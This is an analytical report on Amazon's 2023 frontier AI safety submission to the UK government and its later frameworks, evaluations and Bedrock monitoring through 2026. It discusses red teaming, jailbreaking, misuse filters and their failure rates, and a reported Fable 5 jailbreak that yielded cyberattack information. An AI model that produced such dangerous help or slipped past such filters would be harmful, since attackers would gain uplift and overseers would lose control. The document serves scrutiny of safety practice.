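# Amazon's Frontier AI Safety Policies Submission for the 2023 Bletchley Summit

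## What the UK government asked for and what Amazon sent

Shortly before hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government asked a small group of leading AI companies to explain their safety policies in nine areas. Amazon published its response, *AI Safety Summit - Enhancing Frontier AI Safety* (from here on, the submission), in October 2023. The submission describes how Amazon manages the risks of its AI models. Most of it concerns Titan, Amazon's own family of large language models, and Bedrock, the service through which its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to Titan and to other companies' models.

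The request was voluntary and Amazon decided what to put in its answer, so the text alone is weak evidence of what the company did. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants progress towards smarter-than-human AI halted, argued in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) that companies' behaviour matters and their written answers to governments do not. That seems right as far as it goes, but behaviour is easier to judge against a dated public statement such as Amazon's submission. Outside reviewers Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues tried to grade the submission almost at once, and gave it 58% in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*.

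### The request and its dates

Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, opened formal talks with other countries and AI companies in the week of 4 September 2023. At the same time, the UK government announced five aims for the summit, including working out which safety measures individual organisations should take. Donelan's request for written policies was part of that effort. The government's press release announcing the results, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, came out on 27 October and dates the request only to "last month".

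The summit had a narrow subject. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It focused on two dangers: misuse, such as a model helping someone mount a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international bodies and national policy. The questions sent to the companies were broader, and several invited answers about bias, privacy or copyright.

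The summit followed on 1 and 2 November. AWS was among the companies that met government leaders on the second day to discuss safety testing, according to the UK government (2023). The companies agreed to support independent evaluation of the next versions of their models. Amazon's submission does not include that promise, which came later.

Official accounts differ on how many companies took part. The press release of 27 October lists six: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. On 9 November, the minister Paul Scully listed seven in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), adding Inflection, a start-up that built a conversational assistant. The counts differ because Inflection joined late. MIRI called it "a late addition to the list", and Inflection's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) is dated 30 October, three days after the others. Reviews from the days before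 the summit therefore tend to compare six companies, while the government's list now has seven.

### Nine areas, 42 practices

On the same Friday, the UK government published its own document, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023, "the guide" from here on). The guide sorts 42 practices into the nine areas. They include practices that some companies already followed and others that academics and civil society groups were still considering.

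| Area | What the practices deal with | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Deciding in advance which levels of risk call for new safeguards or a pause as models grow more capable | 7 | New in the guide |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Testing models for dangerous abilities and other harms, partly by having people attack them as an adversary would | 4 | July 2023 commitments |
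| Model reporting and information sharing | Telling governments, other companies, users and the public about models and their risks | 3 | July 2023 commitments |
| Security controls | Protecting systems, including the learned numbers (weights) that make up a model, from thieves and disloyal insiders | 8 | July 2023 commitments |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Giving outsiders a way to report flaws after release | 3 | July 2023 commitments |
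| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Watermarks and other means of recognising what a model produced | 3 | July 2023 commitments |
| Research on risks posed by AI | Studying the risks, building defensive tools and publishing the results | 4 | July 2023 commitments |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Filtering requests and outputs, restricting suspicious users, withdrawing a model in an emergency | 6 | New in the guide |
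| Data input controls and audits | Checking training data before a model learns from it | 4 | New in the guide |

Amazon and six other companies made the July 2023 commitments to the White House. President Biden announced the eight voluntary commitments on 21 July, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). They included testing before release, sharing information about risk and investing in cybersecurity. So 25 of the 42 practices the government asked about were in areas where Amazon had made a public promise three months earlier. The other 17 were in areas added in the guide.

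The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that where those commitments mention particular AI systems, the White House meant models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". That wording excluded models no stronger than the best of mid-2023, and Amazon did not describe Titan as stronger than its rivals' models. A later study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), nonetheless checked Amazon's public conduct against the commitments item by item. It credited the company with, for example, manual red teaming of Titan and membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which AI companies share information.

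### The questions and the guide

Judging the submission against the government's questions gives a different result from judging it against the guide. Amazon was answering the questions, which it reprinted above its answers. The guide came out on the same day as those answers. Scully obscured this distinction in November when he told Parliament that the companies had published their policies in response to the guide.

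In the guide's acknowledgements, the government says it shared the document with the companies before publication, but it gives no date. Amazon may have had all 42 practices while it was writing, or it may have received them when its text was almost finished. The public documents don't show which, so it is unclear how harshly to judge an omission.

The government did not present the practices as requirements either. It wrote in the guide that the document "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted", described it as a potential menu, and left companies to decide which practices suited their models. It warned that some practices might be technically infeasible or undesirable. But it also offered the guide to help readers of the companies' policies see what good policy might look like. It is therefore fair to compare the submission with the guide, as long as gaps are not treated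 as rule violations.

The government's question to the companies and the guide differ most on training data. The government asked how companies collect, curate and manage access to data, and mentioned privacy, copyright and bias. The guide focused more on dangerous knowledge, recommending that companies search training data for material that could make a model more harmful, such as information about weapons manufacturing, and let outsiders examine the data too. A company could answer the government's question in full without covering most of what the guide recommended.

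On AI-generated material, the government similarly asked about "technical measures and policies" against disinformation and deception, and gave acceptable-use rules and public education as examples of what a company might describe. The guide's three practices are all technical: research into identifying generated content, watermarks that survive attempts to remove them, and databases of model outputs. A ban on deceptive use would be a reasonable reply to the question but would not meet any of the three practices.

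The government's questions are sometimes stricter than the guide, however. The government asked companies how quickly they respond to vulnerability reports and to misuse, and how they measure whether their monitoring of misuse works. The guide's three headline practices on vulnerabilities don't include response times. A reviewer who scored a company only against the guide could miss that it had left one of these questions unanswered.

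The government's request and the guide are largely consistent on capability scaling. The government asked for any draft or enacted policy on managing increasingly capable models, including the conditions under which the company would consider it unsafe to keep deploying or developing a model, or would disclose the risk to governments. The guide is more detailed and lists risk thresholds (preset levels of risk that trigger a specified action), safeguards tied to each threshold, preparations for a pause, and outside verification. But the request already included the central demand, which was to name those conditions, so a company that named none would fall short of both.

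The government wrote in its guide that capability scaling was designed for frontier AI, not less capable systems. Whether that excuses Amazon depends on whether Titan was a frontier model in 2023. Amazon used the word "frontier" several times in the submission but never stated whether it regarded Titan as a frontier model.

Soares considered most of the nine items in the government's request reasonable, but found independent risk assessments "glaringly missing". Although the guide includes testing by outside evaluators, Soares wanted a panel of independent actuaries to estimate the total danger created by each company's work, so that governments would not have to rely on the company's own assessment.

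### What Amazon made and what it sold

Amazon opened the submission by describing its "dual role" as a developer of AI and a deployer of AI tools and services. In October 2023 its own general-purpose models were the Titan family. Titan Text followed plain-language instructions to write text, summarise it and answer questions. Titan Embeddings turned text into lists of numbers that a computer can compare, which is useful for search and personalisation. Amazon was still offering Titan Text only to selected customers, in what it called a limited preview, to gather feedback before general release.

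Bedrock was the shop in which Titan stood next to its competitors. By Amazon's own list, customers could use the service to reach these models:

- Claude, from Anthropic
- Jurassic-2, from AI21 Labs
- Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI
- Command and Embed, from Cohere
- Llama 2, from Meta
- the Titan language and embeddings models

Amazon was also investing in Anthropic, its supplier. In *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* (2023), published on 25 September, the same month as Donelan's request, Anthropic announced that Amazon would invest up to $4 billion and that AWS would become Anthropic's primary cloud provider for critical work.

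Amazon's double role limits what a reader can learn from the submission. As Titan's developer, Amazon could describe how it chose the training data, tested the models and protected the weights. For the other models on Bedrock, it could describe the platform's filters and abuse checks, but other companies had trained those models. Anthropic and Meta sent their own policies to the government. AI21 Labs, Cohere and Stability AI, whose models Amazon was also selling, are not on the government's list, so the exercise produced no account from them of how they had trained and tested their models.

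### The document and its copies

The submission starts by introducing Amazon's AI business, and much of this introduction reads like a brochure. Amazon mentions its warehouse robots, delivery drones, Alexa voice assistant and more than 25 years of work on machine learning. It then describes its generative AI products, including CodeWhisperer, which suggests code to programmers, and SageMaker JumpStart, a hub of pretrained models. Few of the systems in the submission's opening paragraph have much to do with frontier AI as the government defined it.

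Amazon's submission contains nine answers, each beneath the government's question. They are in a different order from the guide's sections. For instance, vulnerability reports and misuse come before security, while the guide puts security fourth and misuse eighth. Some headings also differ, which suggests officials wrote the questions before settling the guide's layout. The answers vary widely in length. Amazon wrote fewer than 200 words on capability scaling, for which the guide lists seven practices, and roughly five times as many on security, for which it lists eight.

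The UK government linked to Amazon's submission rather than publishing its text. A gov.uk page dated 27 October 2023 lists all seven companies with one link each, and Amazon's is labelled "Amazon policy". A similar page on the summit's website, the UK government's *Policy Updates* (2023), had a separate link for each company in each of the nine areas. Neither page names the site that hosted Amazon's original, so the government's listing confirms that the submission was official but not where Amazon first posted it.

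A full text survives in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies that the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University maintains. AGORA labels the text an unofficial plain-text copy and warns that footnotes, tables and similar material may be missing. It dates the submission to 1 October 2023, but the date to use is 27 October, when the government announced its publication. The archivists probably knew only the month and entered its first day.

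## How Amazon judged the danger of its own models

Amazon's answer on capability scaling is the shortest of its nine answers, and it bears most directly on frontier AI. The government had asked under what conditions Amazon would stop developing or deploying a model, or disclose a risk. Amazon named none, either here or in its longer answers on evaluation, data and research. It published some conditions in 2025, for a later family of models.

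### Capability scaling

Amazon described how it assessed its current Titan models rather than stating conditions. Staff combined use-case analysis, threat modelling (working out who might abuse a system and how) and red teaming. They then judged whether a model made harm by a malicious person more likely or more severe, compared with a baseline such as access to the internet alone. Amazon reported in one sentence that Titan models "do not pose added safety risks compared to such a baseline".

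Amazon also listed three unsolved problems: researchers had no shared ways to define and measure a "capability", poorly understood how capabilities relate to risk, and had no way to provably enforce limits on what a model does. These difficulties were real, but they don't explain the missing conditions. The UK government conceded in its guide that any set of predefined tests was unlikely to detect every risk reliably, but it still recommended thresholds. It wanted them set deliberately low to leave a margin, revised as the science improved, and specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one.

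The submission's answer on security contains one firm launch rule. A service cannot launch until Amazon has mitigated all significant security risks that its reviewers found. The rule deals with flaws in the service, so a model could pass the review and still be good at helping someone plan an attack.

### The baseline argument

Amazon's claim about Titan rests on four premises, most of them unstated:

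1. What matters is the harm a model adds to what a malicious person could already do.
2. Internet access is a fair measure of what such a person could already do.
3. Amazon's tests would have revealed any important added harm.
4. The tests revealed none.

Counting only added harm makes sense for misuse, because withholding a model that merely repeats what anyone can find with a search engine protects nobody. But the summit also covered loss of control, which can happen without a malicious person. A comparison with internet access is little help in judging that risk, because a search engine doesn't pursue goals of its own.

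The evidence is weakest on whether the tests could have detected any difference Titan made. Amazon didn't describe the tasks, the number of testers, their skill or the time they had. It also didn't disclose whether its safety filters were on, or whether anyone attempted the same tasks without Titan. Without that comparison, red teamers can show that a model gives a dangerous answer, but not whether the answer helped.

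An example with invented numbers shows how much the design matters. Suppose a company asks testers to attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. Among people like these testers, the true success rate is 10% with the internet alone and 25% with the internet and the model, so the model makes success two and a half times as likely. The company tests 20 people without the model and 20 with it, and gets the most likely result, which is two successes in the first group and five in the second.

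That gap is weak evidence that the model helped. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still occur by chance about 41% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups). The company could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant added risk. Even if the model did help that much, the group using it would do no better than the other group in about one trial in seven. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need roughly 100 testers in each group.

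The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose a third group uses a rival chatbot that is already on sale, and 24% of its members succeed. The new model adds only one percentage point compared with that chatbot, though it added 15 compared with the internet alone. If every company compares its model with the ones already available, five releases could together raise the success rate from 10% to 25%, even though each adds only three points.

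The internet alone is the stricter baseline, but Amazon offered it only as an example, and its own service was already selling Claude and Llama 2. Amazon may well have been right about Titan, but it gave readers no way to check.

### Testing without published results

The government asked companies how they gauge the full range of their models' capabilities and their potential for harm in real use. Amazon replied that it tested Titan Text for risks in ten areas: general usefulness, controllability, privacy, security, fairness, safety, robustness, explainability, veracity and alignment. It said staff tested both single components and the whole system during development, before release and after release.

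Amazon used public and internal benchmarks, datasets that imitated customers' expected uses, automated attacks and conventional security tests. Some customers also shared results from tests on their own tasks. For each test, Amazon recorded who ran it, whether people or software supplied the inputs and judged the outputs, and other factors such as statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. The 20-person trial above lacks this power. Amazon was evidently aware of the problem, but it published no power figures or sample sizes.

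Amazon also published no scores and no example of a dangerous behaviour that testers had found and fixed. It listed "safety" as a risk without breaking it down. The UK government's guide suggested testing for several specific dangers that Amazon didn't name: offensive hacking, deception and manipulation, help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself to other computers.

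Amazon hired external red-teaming firms when its developers lacked specialised knowledge, and had independent parties try to "jailbreak" Titan, or get it to break its rules. How much these testers could learn would have depended on their access. The guide recommended giving outside evaluators enough time, versions of the model without safety measures, the ability to train it further, and permission to discuss their findings. Amazon didn't address any of these terms, so although its use of outside testers shows some effort, it provides very little evidence about Titan.

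### Data and research

Amazon trained Titan on licensed data, open-source datasets and "publicly-available data where appropriate". Before adding a dataset, staff reviewed it for bias, toxicity, legal problems and other aspects of quality. This answers part of the government's question, though Amazon didn't explain how it decided which public data was appropriate.

Such a review could easily miss the dangerous knowledge the guide was concerned with. A virology manual can be unbiased, polite and properly licensed, and still teach a model something dangerous. Elsewhere, Amazon mentioned screening out data that could compromise its models' "reliability or safety", but did not describe what it looked for. It also treated the training data as confidential and mentioned no outside audit of it.

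Much of the answer on data is about AWS customers' data. Customers could train a private copy of a model on Bedrock, choose where to store their content and manage their own encryption keys. Amazon promised not to train the original model on that content. These assurances are useful to a business choosing a cloud provider, but they include no information about Titan's training data.

Amazon has since disclosed a little more about Nova, the model family that followed Titan. The *Amazon Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), lists web crawling, licensing, synthetic data and human annotation among the ways Amazon acquires data. But AIAL's *Amazon Nova 2*, an assessment of training-data disclosure, says reviewers could find no public summary for that model.

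The government asked what companies were doing to research societal, safety and security risks, including by providing computing power or access to models. Amazon's largest research grant was a $20 million, three-year programme on fairness in AI, funded jointly with the US National Science Foundation from 2019. The programme had supported 70 faculty members and produced 283 publications. Amazon also offered a yearly cybersecurity grant, which covered generative AI, and about $1 million for fairness research through its research awards, which include AWS credits. Its university hubs had funded more than 120 projects and 65 doctoral fellowships, but Amazon didn't say how many dealt with risk.

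The five papers Amazon chose to describe were about:

- language models that misgender transgender and non-binary people
- measuring bias in face recognition when identity labels are missing
- hiding speakers' identities in software that detects emotion from speech
- removing demographic information from data with a faster statistical method
- training fair models when data on race or similar traits is unavailable

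Four of the five papers are about bias or fairness, and one is about privacy. The guide lists both subjects as research topics. It also lists interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) and alignment (getting a model to behave as its designers intend), but none of the papers is mainly about either. Evaluation is on the list too, and the first two papers offer ways to evaluate AI systems, but both concentrate on bias. Only the first paper is about language generation, which was Titan Text's purpose.

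### From Bletchley to a framework

AWS was one of ten industry participants in the summit's session on testing, held six days after the submission came out, according to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). They and the governments present agreed that developers were responsible for designing and running safety tests, and that governments had a growing role in seeing that outsiders also tested frontier models. The tests were to cover national security, public safety and serious societal harm, before and after deployment. The participants did not set a level of risk at which a company should withhold a model.

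The companies went further at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where Amazon was among the 16 initial signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. It set a "critical capability threshold" in each of three areas:

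- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The model gives expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon.
- **Offensive cyber operations.** The model lets a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
- **Automated AI research.** The model replaces human researchers and fully automates the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

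For weapons and hacking, the help must also amount to "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. The framework therefore keeps a looser version of the 2023 baseline argument, since "tools" could include a rival's chatbot and Amazon set no numerical threshold for "material".

If a model crosses a threshold, the evaluation team reports it to the senior vice-president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders must approve a safeguard plan and then review a test of whether the safeguards work. Amazon promises not to deploy the model publicly until the safeguards are adequate.

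This answers part of the 2023 question, but it covers only deployment. Amazon did not promise to pause development, which the Seoul commitments would require in the extreme case, and its reporting procedure doesn't include telling a government. The gap matters most for automated AI research, because a model able to do that work could be dangerous inside Amazon well before anyone proposed releasing it.

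### The Nova evaluations

Amazon's staff first applied the framework publicly in July 2025. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) judged that the model, then the company's most capable, was safe to release.

For Amazon's biological test, an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, put 120 prompts to Nova Premier, and three experts scored each answer. The model refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold.

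Amazon's framework defines an uplift study as a comparison between people with and without access to the model. Krishna and colleagues reported no such comparison for Nova Premier, so the central evidence for a baseline claim was still missing two years after the submission.

In one hacking exercise, safety filters stopped Nova Premier before it could produce a working attack, and the evaluators attributed several other failures to its safety training. These failures are weak evidence of what the model could do without its safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, raised a similar concern about the tests of automated research and recommended repeating some of them with the filters off. It still concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. In the six research tasks METR re-scored, every solution either didn't work or was materially worse than the reference solution.

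The next evaluation was larger. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*, compared a newer model with two predecessors:

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 34% | 48% | 49% |
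| Solving difficult virology problems | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Hacking challenges, without guidance | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Hacking challenges, with guidance | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

Expert virologists average 22.1% on the virology test, even with internet access, so both newer models beat them. Making a weapon takes much more than answering questions, so these scores don't show that a novice could use either model to make one. The hacking scores are low, but there were only 40 challenges, and the number solved without guidance rose from one to four.

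This time Nemesys ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants. It placed Nova 2.0 Lite below the overall weapons threshold but found "meaningful" uplift in the radiological domain, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of attack planning. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring. Krishna and colleagues did not report the size of the uplift or the number of people in each group.

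That finding would have counted as an added safety risk under the 2023 submission's standard. But helping an attacker plan did not meet the 2025 framework's threshold, which requires a model to enable a non-expert to build and use a weapon reliably. The new threshold is clearer but higher than the test Amazon said Titan had passed.

### Amazon's models in late 2026

The Nova 2.0 Lite evaluation still used the 2025 framework in January 2026. Amazon had promised to revisit the framework at least once a year, so a review was due the following month. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Amazon easily meets the revenue test, but the evaluation gives no figure for computing operations and doesn't mention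 the law, so it doesn't show whether Amazon is covered.

AWS set 14 September 2026 as the end-of-life date for Nova Premier, one of the two evaluated models. Amazon was cutting back work on Premier and several other Nova models to concentrate on a new frontier model, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026). Nova 2.0 Lite reportedly remained in development.

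Meanwhile, Amazon publicly called for "rigorous testing" and safeguards in September, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). In November, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" (Moore, 2026, *'Get the foundation right'*). The government's 2023 question had partly been about when Amazon would use such a brake.

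On 1 December 2026, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, which it calls a frontier model, with open weights. Anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 71.3%. On Amazon's internal software-engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4%, behind Opus 5.5 at 85.3%.

The baseline argument is harder to make for an open release. The UK government had warned in its guide that a company can't recall an open model and that users may be able to remove its safeguards. Amazon's remedy for Nova 2.0 Lite's radiological uplift was better filters and monitoring, which work only while Amazon runs the model. For Ergo, the most important evidence is how much the model helps people without filters or monitoring, including after someone has retrained it to remove its refusals.

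## Service cards, watermarks, misuse monitoring and security

Amazon's other five answers cover its practices for finished models: whom it informs, how it marks their output, how it monitors for misuse, how outsiders can report flaws, and how it guards against theft. These answers are easier to check than the one on capability scaling because they describe specific products and procedures, which Amazon has had three years to keep or change.

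### AI Service Cards

The government asked what information Amazon shared, with whom, in how much detail and why. It also asked how Amazon made sure the information was accurate and useful to readers. Amazon answered almost entirely by describing one kind of document, the AI Service Card. AWS (2022) had launched the format the previous November with cards for three older services, which match faces, read identity documents and transcribe speech.

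Each card, according to Amazon, has four parts:

1. an overview of the service's main features
2. its intended uses and limitations
3. its design, including fairness, explainability and example test results on data typical of a common use
4. advice on deploying the service and getting good performance from it

Such a card would give a business much of what it needs to decide whether to summarise its emails with Titan, but it would not give an official much of what they need to work out whether Titan was dangerous. In its guide, the UK government recommended that before training a model, developers give governments a description of it, the computing power they plan to use and their reasons for thinking the training run is safe. Governments would then get updates during training and full details at release. The public would get a shorter account, covering the model's risks with and without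 its safeguards. The UK government also asked companies to tell governments about safety incidents and near misses. Amazon's answer on reporting doesn't mention governments.

Titan had no service card in October 2023, but Amazon said it was using feedback from the limited preview to develop one. It released the card within about five weeks. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Titan Text Lite and Titan Text Express became generally available on 29 November, and an AWS Community post of the same date mentions the launch of a Titan Text card.

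AWS did not announce a card for Titan Text Embeddings, another Titan model in the submission, until December 2024, when it also announced cards for Titan Image Generator and the first Nova models (AWS, 2024). AWS still uses the format and has published a card for Nova 2 Lite, which it launched in December 2025.

The service cards have remained mostly guides for customers. AWS's *Titan Text Premier*, the card for the most capable Titan text model, compares the family's models by capability and cost and lists six core capabilities, such as dialogue and text generation. Amazon publishes its tests for dangerous capabilities separately, in the Nova evaluations it began releasing in 2025.

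Amazon was still vague about incidents two years after the submission. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains its answers to a voluntary questionnaire for AI developers. When asked whether it reported incident-related information publicly, Amazon replied that it took a "structured approach" and shared insights with relevant stakeholders. It didn't give an example of an incident or name a government it had informed.

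### Watermarks

When the government asked about disinformation and deception, Amazon replied mainly with a list of banned uses. Its new AWS Responsible AI Policy prohibited:

- intentional disinformation or deception
- violating people's privacy, including by unlawful tracking
- depicting someone's voice or likeness without consent
- harming or abusing minors
- harassing people or encouraging harm to them
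- deliberately getting around safety filters
- performing a lethal function in a weapon without human control

These rules give AWS grounds to cut off a customer, but they don't help someone who sees a fake photograph find out where it came from.

Amazon was "actively exploring" watermarks and tools to detect them, but only for multi-modal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. It wanted the watermark to survive manipulation, do little damage to the content and not slow the model down. The first two aims conflict, since a stronger signal is harder to remove but also easier to notice. Amazon gave no targets for these aims and no date.

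Amazon's answer on watermarks left out text, the output of Titan Text, for a good technical reason. The UK government explained in its guide that a developer can make a model slightly more likely to choose certain words, so that a detector recognises the pattern in a long enough passage. But someone can erase the pattern by asking another model to paraphrase the passage. Amazon also didn't say whether images from Stable Diffusion, which it was already selling on Bedrock, carried any mark, and it didn't mention databases of model outputs, the third practice in the guide.

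Amazon turned the exploration into products. It previewed Titan Image Generator on 29 November 2023, with an invisible watermark in every image by default, and released a watermark detection tool in April 2024. In September 2024 it joined the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that develops a standard called Content Credentials. These are signed records attached to a file that show how it was made or edited. Amazon now attaches them to images from Titan Image Generator and its successor, Nova Canvas.

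By October 2025, Amazon was also putting watermarks in Nova Canvas images, Nova Reel videos and Nova Sonic speech. It described the speech watermark as robust and nearly imperceptible but gave no figures for how often any of the watermarks survives editing. It mentioned no watermark for text. Amazon's detection tools check only whether Amazon's own models made something, so a negative result can't show that a picture is real.

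### A request's path through Bedrock

The government's question about misuse had three parts: how companies monitor their models after release, how quickly they respond, and how they know the monitoring works. Amazon answered the first part in some detail. Under the system it described, a request to Titan went through these steps:

1. A customer's application sends a prompt to Bedrock.
2. Filters made of fixed rules and machine-learning classifiers compare the prompt with a set of policies and forbidden topics. If it breaks one, they block it.
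3. The model writes an answer. Amazon has already used human feedback to train it away from unsafe responses.
4. Filters check the answer before the customer receives it.
5. The classifiers label harmful material, in the prompt or the answer, with a type of harm and a level of confidence. Amazon uses these labels to look for repeated violations.
6. If the labels suggest a problem, AWS may ask the customer to explain. It may suspend a customer who carries on, depending on how serious and frequent the violations are, how far the customer cooperates and whether the customer has safeguards of its own.

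Amazon added that Bedrock stored neither prompts nor answers, and that no person reviewed them during classification. A hospital or bank could therefore use a model without worrying that an AWS employee would read its patients' or clients' details, or that an attacker would steal them from a log.

But it also made misuse harder to investigate. Suppose Bedrock handles a million requests and 100 of them are attempts to do harm. The classifiers catch 90 of those and wrongly flag 0.5% of the harmless requests, which is about 5,000. Fewer than two in every 100 flags are real. Staff could discover this by reading a sample if the text were on file, but with only the labels they would see about 5,090 suspected violations and have no way to tell which were real. A higher confidence threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the real attempts.

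Following the UK government's advice would have required storing some usage data. The government suggested that companies sample blocked requests to estimate how often their filters are wrong, and audit usage logs at random. It warned that investigators might need logs from several months earlier in severe cases. It also recommended combining automated and human review, because software can miss intricate cases and people can't read everything. But it acknowledged that keeping logs for longer could harm privacy disproportionately, so Amazon's choice was defensible, although Amazon didn't discuss the drawbacks.

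Amazon could still have measured how well its filters worked on test prompts written by its own staff, but it published no results from any such tests, and it gave no response times. Human staff on AWS's Trust & Safety team did investigate reports of abuse from outsiders. The guide also told companies to prepare for and rehearse the emergency withdrawal of a model, but Amazon described only how it would suspend a customer.

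### Other companies' models

Some of these safeguards belonged to Titan and others to Bedrock. The difference is easy to miss in the submission because Amazon often moves from one to the other within a paragraph.

| Statement in the submission | Titan | Other companies' models on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon screens training data and trains the model against unsafe answers | Yes | No, the developer does this |
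| Amazon is preparing a service card | Yes | No |
| Amazon protects the model's weights | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Filters check prompts and answers | Yes | Unclear |
| Bedrock doesn't store prompts or answers | Yes | Yes |
| AWS may suspend customers who break the rules | Yes | Yes, including the developer's own rules |

In an early version of its documentation page *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS didn't commit to running the filters, writing only that it "may run these classifiers on both Titan and third-party model usage". It also reserved the right to send anonymised statistics from the classifiers to third-party developers. Those developers couldn't see the prompts, so Anthropic, for example, had to rely on AWS to notice misuse of Claude on Bedrock.

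Amazon still said in its October 2025 G7 report that Bedrock did not store or review prompts. That changed on 9 June 2026, when it began offering Claude Fable 5, a version of Anthropic's powerful Mythos model with added safeguards. To use it, customers had to agree to 30 days' storage and human review, and AWS told them that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". AWS relayed Anthropic's explanation that some patterns of misuse "are not visible from a single exchange". This is a strong argument against relying only on the kind of monitoring Amazon described in 2023.

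Customers objected to the change. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes the security researcher Chris Farris, who argued that Bedrock's entire value had been its neutral position between companies and model providers. A German user called the change a deal breaker. Someone working with health data asked whether Anthropic would sign the privacy contract that US law required, since the existing one was with AWS.

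AWS later found a compromise, which it sets out in the current version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*:

- **Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.** AWS keeps all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review those that a classifier flags. Customers in a special programme are exempt until the end of 2026.
- **OpenAI's models, apart from four named exceptions.** AWS keeps only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically. Eligible customers can ask for an exemption.
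- **Images that appear to show child sexual abuse.** AWS may store and review them, and may report them to the authorities.

AWS no longer passes stored material to the developers. Customers have to opt in before using either Fable model. AWS's *Data retention* confirms that nothing has changed for older Claude models.

For the Fable models, this is close to what the UK government recommended in 2023, with logs, a time limit and both automated and human review. But the pressure came from the developer, Anthropic, whose *Covered Models* policy makes 30 days' storage the default minimum on every platform that offers these models, including Google's and Microsoft's. None of Amazon's own models is on AWS's storage list. For customised Nova models that customers run on SageMaker, another AWS service, *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* still commits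 AWS to fully automated checks with no human review. Nova's lower capabilities may justify the difference, though Amazon hasn't made that argument.

### Reporting vulnerabilities

The government asked how companies encouraged outsiders to report flaws in their models and how quickly they dealt with the reports. Amazon said it was extending its existing channels for reporting security flaws to its AI products. It promised to investigate every report quickly, notify affected customers and publish bulletins about significant problems. It offered no reward for reports and did not specify a response time.

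Amazon also didn't say what counted as a flaw when it invited reports about "our AI products and services". Ordinary security channels deal with bugs that engineers can fix, such as a way to read another customer's files. The UK government wanted reports to cover much more, including jailbreaks, bias and models that pursue something other than what their users intend. It conceded that conventional bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws, don't transfer easily to such problems. Developers may not know how to fix a jailbreak, and publishing one that they can't fix helps attackers. In its 2025 G7 report, Amazon said it was investing in bug bounties but didn't say whether they covered jailbreaks.

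Amazon also said it intended to share information about frontier risks with other companies. In May 2024 it joined the Frontier Model Forum, and in the G7 report it described the forum as a place to share findings and adopt other companies' recommendations. This fulfils the stated intention but doesn't show how much Amazon has shared.

There is better evidence from June 2026. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5 that gave users information they could use in a cyberattack, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. This matched what Amazon had said in the submission, that it would pass abuse reports affecting another company's product to that company.

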